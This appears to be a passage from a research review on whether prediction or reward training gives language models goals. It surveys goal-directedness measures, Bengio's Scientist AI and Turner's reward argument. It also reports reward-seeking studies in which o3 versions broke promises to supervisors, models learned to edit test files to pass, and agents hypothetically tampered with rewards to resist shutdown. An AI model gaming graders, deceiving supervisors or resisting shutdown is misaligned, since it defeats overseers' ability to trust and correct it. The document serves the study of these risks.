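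Tests on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters fit this account. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but instruction-tuned models were not. Base models were also not reliably calibrated when they reasoned in writing first, because they could not easily predict what their answers would be. This may be why *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that models were badly overconfident in mathematics even before they were trained on verifiable rewards. That training made the overconfidence worse.

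*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, using the same starting models. GRPO improved accuracy more, but the supervised models were much better calibrated, including on unfamiliar data.

A different reward can fix much of this. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a reward for calibration to the usual reward for correct answers. The resulting models were about as accurate as models trained on the usual reward alone. Their calibration also improved on new kinds of questions, where the usual reward had made calibration worse. The calibration reward can be a penalty equal to the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 70 percent chance of being right, the model minimizes its average penalty by stating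 70 percent.

### When concentration is useful

When a question has one right answer, a user who will read only one reply wants the most likely answer every time, so some of the loss of variety is an improvement. On a set of basic programming tasks, Karouzos and colleagues attribute 38 percent of the loss to less variety among correct answers and the rest to the removal of wrong ones. On tests of instruction following, less variety among correct answers accounted for 83 percent of the loss. Users who can check many attempts, as in pass@k, have more reason to want variety. Even in creative writing, a language model rated the Think and Instruct versions' stories above the base model's more than 97 percent of the time, although those stories resembled one another much more.

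Simulated surveys need varied answers, and training reduces that variety. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer opinion questions as people with different backgrounds, asking each simulated person the same question 50 times. For 57 percent of the pairs of person and question, the model gave the same answer every time. The combined answers had a distance of 0.46 from the real survey results. Asking the model once for the whole distribution of opinion reduced this to 0.22. This doesn't work with every model, though. In tests by Arabi and colleagues, the small Qwen model's written probabilities were as inaccurate as its samples.

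Forecasts get worse in a similar way. If the chance of rain is 70 percent and a model predicts rain in every sample, a user who reads the share of samples that predict rain as a probability gets 100 percent. That forecast has an average squared error of 0.30, compared with 0.21 for a forecast of 70 percent.

When searching for new ideas, more samples help little if they repeat the first. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B to answer under numbered roles. An answer earns a reward for differing from the other roles' answers, but only if it is good enough. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the original model gave 18 different shades and the trained one gave 40. The user can leave out the role number when a question calls for a single answer.

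## The argument that prediction training produces no goals

A model trained to imitate the survey drivers keeps taking Hill Road when roadworks slow traffic there, because its loss does not include travel time. Some researchers conclude from such cases that prediction training, unlike reward training, gives a model no goals. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as having a goal, and two precise definitions have been proposed.

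### Two tests for goal-directedness

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit meets this definition because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly reduces the flow of water, but it would not change shape if the pipe were wider.

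The argument's main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but slips on ice and goes the other way 25 percent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. To test the mouse, an experimenter lowers this to 10 percent, lets the mouse play many rounds, and checks whether it now chooses left. Moving the cheese in a single round would not test anything, because the mouse could not learn of the change.

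MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask instead how well a goal predicts what a system does. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness. For a single decision with n possible actions, the calculation is as follows:

1. Choose a utility function, which gives each outcome a number.
2. For each level of success at that goal, find the most random policy that reaches it. This policy gives action a in situation s a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility of a in s). At β = 0 it chooses at random, and a higher β means more success.
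3. Find the β that best predicts the system's actions.
4. Compare those predictions with random guessing: score = average of [log π(a | s) − log(1/n)], where π is the best-fitting policy.

Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and moves toward it 80 percent of the time. The best-fitting policy does the same, and its average log-probability for the mouse's moves is −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two actions. A mouse that moves at random scores zero, as does any system that cannot affect the outcome.

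The score depends heavily on which outcomes the experimenter considers. If the utility function can refer to the actions themselves, any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, because its goal could be to do exactly that. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text would reveal little. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds further problems with their definition and concludes that no objective measurement is possible.

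### A thermostat and two chess players

Suppose a room is too cold half the time and too warm the other half, and a thermostat switches the heater on or off accordingly. The goal of keeping the room at the set temperature predicts every decision, so the thermostat scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse.

Suppose someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat fails the adaptation test. Kenton and colleagues point out that designers who knew of the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. The score stays at 0.69 after the rewiring because the measure does not distinguish a policy that reliably makes an outcome worse from one that reliably makes it better. MacDermott and colleagues mention a version of the measure that would give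 a negative score in such cases.

Suppose the recorded chess players face a position with two legal moves, one that wins and one that loses, and choose the winning move 80 percent of the time. A perfect clone chooses it equally often, so the clone and the players both score 0.19 for the goal of winning. A player trained on reward until it always finds the winning move scores 0.69.

If engineers then reverse the rules so that whoever gives checkmate loses, both programs still play for checkmate, because their parameters are fixed and their input shows only the board. If the reward-trained player is trained again under the new rules, it learns to avoid giving checkmate. Training the clone again on the old records changes nothing, and new records would change its play only because the people playing had adapted to the new rules.

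| System | Adapts with fixed parameters | Adapts when built or trained again | Score for temperature or winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes, if the designers know of the change | 0.69 |
| Cloned chess player | No | Only with new records | 0.19 |
| Reward-trained chess player | No | Yes | 0.69 |

The two tests therefore give conflicting results for the clone. It is as goal-directed as its demonstrators by MacDermott and colleagues' measure, but neither finished chess player is an agent under Kenton and colleagues' test, which instead identifies the process of reward training as an agent.

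### The argument and its defenders

The argument that prediction training produces no goals has four steps:

1. Training favors only changes that lower the model's loss.
2. With a fixed dataset, a prediction cannot change the recorded answer that determines its loss.
3. Training therefore never favors a prediction for its effects on the world.
4. A model becomes goal-directed only if training favors outputs for their effects.

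The argument's best-known defenders are Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues at the nonprofit LawZero. Their paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines a goal-directed system as one that prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. By this definition, a classifier trained on log loss has no goal, but it would have one if the loss gave double weight to one class. In the traffic survey, counting every River Road trip twice would raise the best model's probability for River Road from 70 to 82 percent with no change in the evidence.

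The paper also says that a language model trained only to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed, but does not conclude that such a model is safe. People have goals, so a model that imitates their writing imitates agents, and it may reproduce their deception or efforts to preserve themselves. Similarly, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) say in *The Scientist AI* that a text model has no goals as a predictor but often behaves like an agent when a program samples text from it.

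Bengio's group therefore applies the full argument to a different kind of predictor, which it calls Scientist AI and is still developing. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the most detailed account. Their predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, and it differs from a base language model in three main ways:

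- Its training data distinguish facts from claims. If a website states that the Earth is flat, the data record only that this source made the claim at a certain time. Whether the claim is true is a hidden variable for the predictor to estimate.
- It starts from random parameters instead of a pretrained language model, so it does not inherit habits of imitation.
- Its training never uses the consequences of releasing its answers. This rule also covers the choice between saved versions of the model.

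*AI Safety* (2026) states that the predictor can forecast how an action would change the world, but that causing the change does not raise its training objective.

The design still allows for agents. A separate program can propose actions and block any whose predicted probability of harm is too high. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio argued that the predictor itself could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be this reliable in practice, or ready in time to matter.

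### Forecasts that change what they predict

The survey drivers finished their trips before any training began, so no prediction could change the recorded answers. But when a model trains on new outcomes, its predictions can affect those outcomes. If a popular app forecasts a jam on River Road, for example, many drivers will take Hill Road and the jam may never form.

Bengio and colleagues analyze a simple case in which a marker moves one step left or right along a number line. The probability of a step to the right equals the predictor's published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25 and 75 percent. Every forecast in this range is therefore correct, so a predictor could steer the marker without being miscalibrated.

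Whether training would favor steering depends on how it uses the outcomes. A forecast of 75 percent makes the marker easier to predict, so its average log loss is 0.562, compared with 0.693 for a forecast of 50 percent. If engineers release several models and keep the one with the lowest loss, they select for models that push the marker in one direction.

In this example, ordinary gradient updates don't create pressure to influence the world. When the model forecasts a step to the right with probability q, steps to the right and left occur with probabilities q and 1 − q. A step to the right pushes the forecast up in proportion to 1/q, and a step to the left pushes it down in proportion to 1/(1 − q), so the pushes cancel on average. Whether the same loss rewards influence over the world therefore depends on how engineers use it.

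Bengio and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the results of released forecasts out of the training run that produced the predictor. The predictor must still be able to forecast the effects of its own answers, so they treat a published forecast as an intervention. A program asks how likely a step to the right would be if the system published, say, 60 percent. It then looks for a forecast that matches the answer to its own question:

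q = Q(step right | do(publish q)),

where Q is the predictor's probability. In this example every q from 25 to 75 percent qualifies, so the program has to choose between them by rules that people can inspect. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such what-if questions remains an open problem.

The results of past forecasts may also enter the dataset for a later training run. The data is fixed within each run, but selection across many runs can act as a reward, as it does when a model is retrained on its own successes.

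Bengio and colleagues define indifference to consequences formally by requiring that a predictor treat outcomes alike if they differ only by a symmetry of the prior. In the marker example, left and right are mirror images, so the forecast of a step right from position 3 must equal the forecast of a step left from position −3. A predictor that steers toward position 5 breaks this rule because it favors a step right from both positions. But one that steers toward zero obeys it, since it favors left from 3 and right from −3. The condition therefore rules out some goals but not all, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge.

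### Planning that improves prediction

Even if training never rewards effects on the world, a model might learn to plan because planning helps it predict. Paul Christiano's essay *Optimization and goals* describes a related system, in which one network updates a memory after each observation and another uses that memory to choose an action. Training rewards each action for how much people approve of it at that step. The actions in the training data are fixed, so training never credits an action for its later effects.

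The memory has limited space, however, so the network that manages it does best if it predicts which facts the system will need later and keeps those. It thus learns to make choices for their long-term effect, but only their effect on the system's own performance.

These choices can affect what happens next when the system is in use, but not in training. Writing a fact down makes it easier to remember, so the memory network might store a false memory that the user asked for a note. The system would then write the note, which would briefly lower the approval it receives but raise it on many later occasions. Christiano presents this as a hypothetical failure and is unsure whether it would appear before or after human-level performance.

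The predictor of Bengio and colleagues keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to plan across many questions. It could still plan within a single answer. A network would better predict a strong chess player's moves in unfamiliar positions if it learned a general way of finding good moves. The same planning procedure might help it predict generals, shoppers and engineers, so training for low loss may favor general planning.

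Such machinery doesn't by itself give the predictor a goal. A program can calculate a player's best move to predict what the player will do, without choosing its forecast to help anyone win. The danger is that the predictor could come to use the same machinery to choose its own outputs.

Bengio and colleagues address this danger with a bound. They group all possible predictors by their loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group at random initialization, and let C be the most by which training multiplies the share within a group. Then

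probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require the predictor to make many coordinated errors, repeatedly understating the danger of its answers. Bengio similarly argues in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small part of the space of predictors. They expect C to be small because nothing in training directly favors causing harm.

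The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions of C and R, so the safety case depends on whether both numbers are small. The paper gives arguments for this but no measurements. One reason for doubt is that if most accurate predictors contain a general planner, a small change in how they use it might produce many coordinated errors. The paper acknowledges that dangerous predictors might not be rare if the changes that make them dangerous barely affect the loss. It also proposes comparing models with the same loss to test whether gradients or other quantities available to the training process predict a stand-in for danger.

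### Predicting people who have goals

An ordinary language model can behave as if it had goals without a hidden planner, because it imitates people who have them. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas argued that predicting text can lead a model to infer the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions. In an essay the same year, janus proposed the "simulators" view, which distinguishes the model from the characters it produces and compares the model to the laws of physics, which have no goals, although they govern people who do.

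This distinction offers little protection if a program carries out what a character writes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a prompt can lead a model to imitate a particular kind of person, and that developers cannot anticipate every prompt or every person. Imitation also does not necessarily limit a model to human ability, because the model can use search tools and run as many cooperating copies.

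A commenter on a post by gwern argued that a model trained to predict recorded data is somewhat goal-directed, because it has to simulate goal-directed agents, but that its training mainly requires it to cover all the possibilities. On this view, repeatedly reinforcing the model's own samples makes it more goal-directed, because this improves their quality and reduces their variety. The chess scores fit this view, since the clone scored 0.19 and the reward-trained player scored 0.69. The clone's score comes entirely from its demonstrators and would be zero if they had moved at random.

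### Whether the difference shows in behavior

Two systems can behave identically even if only one works out the consequences of its actions. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* discusses two tic-tac-toe players, one that searches through continuations and one that looks up each move in a table. If the table contains the moves that the search would choose, the two players are indistinguishable in ordinary games. The essay relates this to the psychological distinction between goal-directed behavior, which depends on knowledge of consequences, and habits, which are triggered by a stimulus.

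If the rules of chess change, a player that searches for moves can use the new rules immediately, while a table of stored moves still gives the old ones. But testing whether a model adapts to new rules doesn't always distinguish a model with a goal from one that imitates a person with a goal. Suppose a language model's prompt includes a new rule that giving checkmate loses the game. A model that predicts human players well would avoid checkmate, because people who read the rule would. It would adapt without any change to its parameters, even though it had only learned to predict.

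Changing the person described in the prompt is more informative. If the prompt describes a player who is losing on purpose, a good predictor plays to lose, whereas a model with its own goal of winning should still try to win. A better predictor of a weak player reproduces that player's blunders more accurately, while a model that aims to win makes fewer blunders as it improves.

Whether a goal belongs to the model or only to a character it imitates may not matter within a single task. If an agent imitates a determined hacker and a program executes its commands, the victim suffers the same harm either way. The distinction matters more afterward, because a new prompt can replace the character but may not remove a goal that the model has in every context.

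If developers fine-tune a model on demonstrations by people who all pursue one outcome, the model may pursue that outcome under almost any prompt. It could score as highly as its demonstrators on either test of goal-directedness, even though its training rewarded only accurate prediction. The claim that goals arise only when training rewards outputs for their effects is therefore doubtful for models that imitate people, even if it holds for a predictor that estimates facts.

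### Whether reward training produces reward-seekers

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that a model trained on reward will not necessarily seek reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Such a person would rather get the reward of eating pizza without eating it than eat the pizza without the reward. A 2023 note limits the essay to policy-gradient methods such as PPO that do not plan with a model of the environment.

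Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. Training strengthens the computations that led to the reward, such as recognizing trash and carrying it, but it doesn't automatically create a desire for the button press. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press it. Pressing the button would make the robot more likely to press it again, and a robot that cares about removing trash would then remove less.

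One objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce agents that pursue reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people mostly pursue other things. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If a robot earns reward by reaching a goal, and the goal is always the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

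Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning finds a reward-maximizing policy, but Turner points out that they assume conditions real training doesn't meet, such as the agent trying every possible action. An agent that did this would soon destroy itself. And a policy gradient can't reinforce pressing the button if the robot never presses it in training.

A commenter on the essay agreed that learned policies are probably not pure optimizers of anything, but was skeptical of Turner's account because deep reinforcement learning typically uses gradient descent to find policies that earn a lot of reward.

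*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* defends the opposite conclusion. It accepts that an agent may have no chance to tamper with its reward in training, but argues that a sufficiently capable agent would generalize from that training to tampering. Each of the agent's past successes ended with a high number in a certain memory location. An agent that understood this could get the maximum reward at every step by controlling that location, and would then have a reason to stop people from shutting the agent down. The paper compares such an agent to a bear cub that performs tricks for fish but takes the fish once it is grown.

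This argument shows what the best policy for collecting reward would do, but not that training finds such a policy, which Turner disputes. Turner's argument has a similar gap. If the button press always follows the removal of trash, a robot that aims for the press and one that aims for a clean room can behave identically and earn the same rewards. Which robot training produces then depends on which goal the network learns more easily.

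Turner acknowledges that the training setup could affect this. Varied training might strengthen thoughts about reward, because those thoughts can help with many different tasks, while thoughts about trash help with only one. Turner also leaves open what happens when reward training starts from a pretrained language model. Today's leading language models are pretrained and then trained on many kinds of tasks, so Turner's argument is less certain to hold for them than for the trash robot.

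Even if Turner is right, reward training can still produce goals. The trash robot pursues a clean room, and Turner quotes Quintin Pope's remark that such an AI might seize the button to stop people from changing its values. The AI would then be seeking power without seeking reward.

Turner's evolutionary example also weakens the case that prediction training produces no goals. If selection for genetic fitness produced people who care about other things, selection for accurate prediction might produce a model that does more than predict.

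## What tests of trained models show about goal pursuit

Turner's trash robot earns the same reward whether it aims for a clean room or for the button press that follows, so researchers cannot tell from its behavior in training which one it pursues. They can find out by testing the trained robot in situations where the two outcomes no longer occur together and seeing which one it pursues.

### The coin and the wall

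An early demonstration used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent whose only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin always lay against the wall at the right end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still played competently but pursued the wrong outcome, tending to miss the coin and run to the end of the level.

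Training had given the agent no reason to prefer the coin to the wall, since reaching either meant reaching both. The more often Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random during training, the less often the agent ran to the wall without collecting the coin. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that scattering coins over the last 20 percent of the level during training was enough for the agent to later collect coins anywhere in it.

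The CoinRun experiments support Turner's claim that a reward-trained agent can learn to pursue something that accompanied its reward. They did not include a clone or a return-conditioned model, so they do not show that reward training is more prone to this than prediction. A clone trained on recordings of a player who always ran right to reach the coin might also run past a coin in the middle of the level, because the recordings would be just as ambiguous about the goal.

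### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In reward training, an automated grader scores a language model's outputs. A model that seeks the grader's approval behaves the same as one that does what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell these models apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed models' beliefs about the grader so that the two aims conflicted. They define reward-seeking as how much those beliefs affect what a model does.

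The simplest way to create a conflict is to describe the grader in the prompt. In an example from OpenAI's summary of *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a user asked for a random odd number, while stray metadata showed a grader that rewarded even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training answered 4. But a capable model may disbelieve such a prompt or recognize it as a test. In a similar case, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code in the style users preferred.

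Højmark and colleagues instead taught the beliefs through fine-tuning:

1. A language model writes about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and internal memos, according to which the grader rewards one coding style. It writes as many again in which a rival authority, such as the users, prefers the opposite style.
2. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the tested model on all these documents with an ordinary next-token loss.
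3. They fine-tune a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
4. They give both copies the same coding tasks and compare how often each style appears.

If the copies consistently write in the style they associate with the grader, the model favors the grader over the rival. The test needs a rival because a model that learns only about the grader may infer that users want the same style and adopt it to please them. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made a similar inference in an early experiment. After reading that EU law required a certain style, it reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style.

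The documents describe only what each authority rewards or prefers. If they also described AI systems that obeyed the grader, the tested model could imitate those systems.

### Results for o3

The researchers tested four versions of o3 from one run of reward training for capabilities, without safety training. They used three style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. Testing all six pairs of authorities on each style choice in both directions took 36 fine-tuned copies of each version.

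Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against each of the three other authorities. The gaps between those three changed comparatively little, which suggests that the later versions had not simply become more responsive to anything in the documents. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python problems but smaller and less certain on longer programming exercises.

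Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish the task only by using it. One set of documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
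|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The study mostly reports such gaps in log-odds because percentages near 0 or 100 have little room to change. The gap in log-odds grows from 0.7 in the early version to 4.2 in the late one.

The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it read any documents, so the documents in the first column did not make it dishonest. Those in the second column made it far more honest, although they also stated that its developers' leaders wanted the task finished. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level, perhaps because both discuss honesty so much. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same contrast between the two versions.

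The models' written reasoning was a less sensitive measure of how the early and late versions differed. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, each version reasoned openly about the grader in about 30 percent of its transcripts.

### How far the o3 result reaches

Højmark and colleagues tested their method on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat. Both had learned from reward on coding problems that they could pass the tests by editing the test files. On short Python problems, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favor from 33 to 86 percentage points for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned this way of cheating, so the models had apparently learned a broader habit of pleasing the grader.

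The other check matters more for comparing training objectives, because the researchers used a prediction loss to create models with known aims. They instructed gpt-oss-120b to act for one authority, kept only the runs whose final action matched that authority's wishes, and removed mentions of the instruction from the reasoning. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these runs. On short Python problems, the copy trained to act for the grader sided with the grader over users by 81 percentage points.

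Gpt-oss-120b had already been trained on reward, and choosing runs by their outcome is itself a kind of reward. But the last training step had the model imitate a fixed set of examples, and that step made its behavior depend strongly on its beliefs about the grader. A high score on the test therefore doesn't prove that a reward objective produced the behavior.

The method failed in one case, where the copy trained to please users slightly favored the grader over them on three of the four coding tests. The researchers attribute this to incomplete training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already tended to favor the grader.

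The increase over training comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. Some other authority, such as OpenAI's written specification for its models, might influence behavior more than the grader does. Fine-tuning could also have changed the models in unintended ways. Because the researchers had to revise the documents many times to get reliable results, a failure to find reward-seeking in a new model might just mean that the documents used to test it were unsuitable.

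That last limit makes a later attempt to repeat the experiment hard to interpret. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tested Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3's developers published versions from before and after reward training on checkable tasks. Comparing them is valuable because the o3 study had no version from before reward training. Reward training may not always produce reward-seeking, Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, or the documents may not have worked on Olmo.

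The o3 study also did not test a base model, or a model trained only by behavior cloning or return conditioning. A base model might side with the grader only because it predicts that the AI system described in the prompt would, so researchers testing one would also have to vary the character in the prompt.

### Cheating, grading and instrumental goals

Reward-seeking can be confined to situations that resemble training. The essay *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment that Qi and colleagues at Anthropic published in August 2026. They trained a version of Claude on the most flawed environments they could find, and it learned to cheat on graded tasks. On alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than the regular model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it would comply with requests it had refused if the researchers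 told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible.

Cheating rates don't measure whether a model seeks reward. A model can learn one trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about graders, and a reward-seeker can behave well if it expects the grader to punish cheating. In June 2026, the evaluation organization METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. By December, TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* had reported much lower rates for newer models on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of cases, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent, and models from several other developers in more than 10 percent. The METR and Gray Swan results come from different tests, and neither is evidence of why the newer models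 cheat less.

Another kind of test looks for instrumental goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, which are useful for almost any other goal. He and colleagues (2025) compared the pursuit of such goals in language models trained directly by reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, and in models trained on human feedback. Both groups had been trained on reward, so a difference between them would show the effect of the kind of reward, not of training on reward rather than prediction.

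Okcu and colleagues measured goal pursuit more directly in their grid with a key and a locked door. They used gpt-oss-20b's moves to estimate how much it valued each position, then used these values to predict its moves in other positions. With four possible moves, random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The predictions were right 29.2 percent of the time when the model moved without reasoning and 45.2 percent when it reasoned first. The moves of a program that always took a shortest route were much easier to predict, so a weak method does not fully explain the low figures. Reasoning apparently made the model's moves more consistent with a single set of preferences. But gpt-oss-20b was trained on both prediction and reward, and the study had no base model for comparison.

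### Why a habit spreads in reward training

If reward training does increase reward-seeking, we would like to know why. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows a tool from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, to track how common a trait becomes during training. Let s be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 otherwise, and let w be the factor by which training multiplies the answer's probability. The average of w over the model's old answers is 1, because the probabilities must still sum to 1. If each answer either has the trait or lacks it throughout, then

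change in the trait's share = average of (w × s) − average of s = covariance of w and s.

A trait spreads if answers that have it gain more probability than answers that don't, even if the trait didn't cause their success. Suppose half of a model's programs contain comments, and those programs pass their tests 60 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the rest. Half of all programs pass, so retraining on the successes doubles the probability of each passing program (w = 2) and reduces that of each failing one to zero (w = 0). The share with comments rises from 50 to 60 percent (0.5 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.6), although the tests ignore comments.

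If each later round uses new problems with the same success rates, the odds of a comment grow by a factor of 1.5 per round, and after ten rounds 98 percent of programs have comments. Prediction training on a fixed set of programs, 60 percent of which have comments, would not raise the share above 60 percent.

In a simulation with a small set of possible answers, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* kept the reward the same and varied only how a trait was related to answer quality. Traits became more common when they went with higher reward and rarer when they went with lower reward. The paper then tests how well the equation tracks changes in small language models.

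*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a separate framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the pressures that make traits more or less common so that researchers can compare them. The framework predicts that when the total amount of training is fixed, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

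A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose training lasts 12 rounds, and each round doubles the odds of any strategy that helps with that round's task. Each trick that works on only one task starts out 1,000 times as common as a general strategy that works on all of them. If every round uses the same task, the trick for that task and the general strategy both double 12 times, so their ratio stays the same. If the rounds use 12 different tasks, each trick doubles once while the general strategy doubles 12 times. The general strategy then gains on each trick by a factor of 4,096/2 = 2,048 and ends up about twice as common as each trick.

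An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, reaches a similar conclusion from its own toy model. In this model, reasoning about reward can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, as long as training is varied enough. For each tenfold drop in its starting probability, the variety needed grows by about the same factor.

These models support Turner's suggestion that varied training might strengthen thoughts about reward. But careful work and following the user's instructions also work across tasks, so varied training would strengthen them for the same reason wherever the grader rewards them. Seeking reward has an advantage over them only on tasks where the grader rewards something else. The o3 results fit the theory but do not test it, because the researchers compared stages of one run and did not vary how diverse the training was.

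Varying the coin's position across CoinRun levels made the agent more likely to pursue the coin, as intended, because running to the wall no longer earned the reward. More varied tasks cannot separate a reward-seeker's goal from reward in this way, because reward is its goal. They can expose a reward-seeker only if the grader gives its behavior a low score, and a reward-seeker that predicts the grader correctly avoids low scores.

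### Plans inside networks

Behavior alone cannot always show whether a model works out the consequences of its actions, so some researchers look for plans in a network's internal activity. Bush and colleagues (2025) found them in a network trained on reward to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The network had no built-in search procedure, yet the researchers could tell from its activity where it would later push the boxes, and could change its moves by altering that activity. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) reports that agents trained on reward to find food in a simulated world also learned to plan ahead implicitly. The agents explored systematically and remembered where the food was.

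Networks trained with a prediction loss can also learn to plan. Jenner and colleagues (2024) found that the neural network in the chess program Leela looks ahead to later moves, even when it plays without search. But that network is trained to predict the results of a search designed to win, which makes it an example of expert iteration. Its planning is therefore poor evidence about what a network would learn from recorded human games.

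The evidence from networks trained only on recorded games is weaker. For example, Othello-GPT (2022) learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. Researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity, although it had never seen a board. A network needs to keep track of the board to predict legal moves, but it doesn't need to look ahead.

A predictor can work out a player's plan without aiming for the plan's result, so even clear evidence of a plan in a network would not show that the network has a goal. Similarly, a network that chooses its own chess moves has to work out the opponent's best reply, but this doesn't mean it has the goal of making the opponent win.

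The network may also not use the information researchers find inside it. Okcu and colleagues could read facts from gpt-oss-20b's internal activity, such as whether it was carrying the key, but editing that activity gave them little control over its next move. When they replaced its written reasoning with reasoning from another decision, its move usually followed the new text. Yet the text was not a complete record of the decision. When the researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced a choice, the preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through, a median of 523 tokens before the model committed to it in writing.

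Evidence of a goal is stronger when researchers find an internal representation of an outcome and show that it guides behavior toward that outcome. Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5, which Højmark and colleagues summarize, come closer to this standard. During reward training, the model increasingly distinguished between environments that were easy and hard to exploit. When the researchers suppressed its representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward. The representation therefore helped the model earn reward, possibly by helping it understand the tasks.

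### The missing experiment

No test described so far changes only the training objective and then checks for goal pursuit. A full experiment would include four familiar methods, which differ in two ways.

| Objective | Recorded trajectories | The model's own trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Match an expert's actions | Behavior cloning | DAgger |
| Maximize return | Offline policy gradient | Online policy gradient |

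The left column offers the cleanest comparison. Two copies of the same network, with the same starting parameters, would learn from the same recordings. One copy would train on the usual prediction loss. For a single decision, the other would maximize the average over the recordings of

(p/p₀) × return.

As before, p₀ is the probability that the recorded agents chose an action, p is the model's probability for it, and the average equals the model's expected return. With the roadworks on Hill Road, training on the same 1,000 trips would lead the predictor to take River Road 70 percent of the time and the reward-trained copy to take it always. In longer tasks, the ratios p/p₀ for all the steps are multiplied together and the product becomes very noisy, so the experiment would need short tasks or very many recordings.

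The researchers would then fix the parameters and change how actions lead to outcomes. Suppose the models drive through a simulated town, and the test closes a road that every recorded driver used, with a barrier and a sign announcing the closure. The recordings would have to include closures elsewhere in the town, or neither copy could learn what the sign means. A copy that pursues the destination should find another route, while one that has only learned a habitual route should drive up to the barrier.

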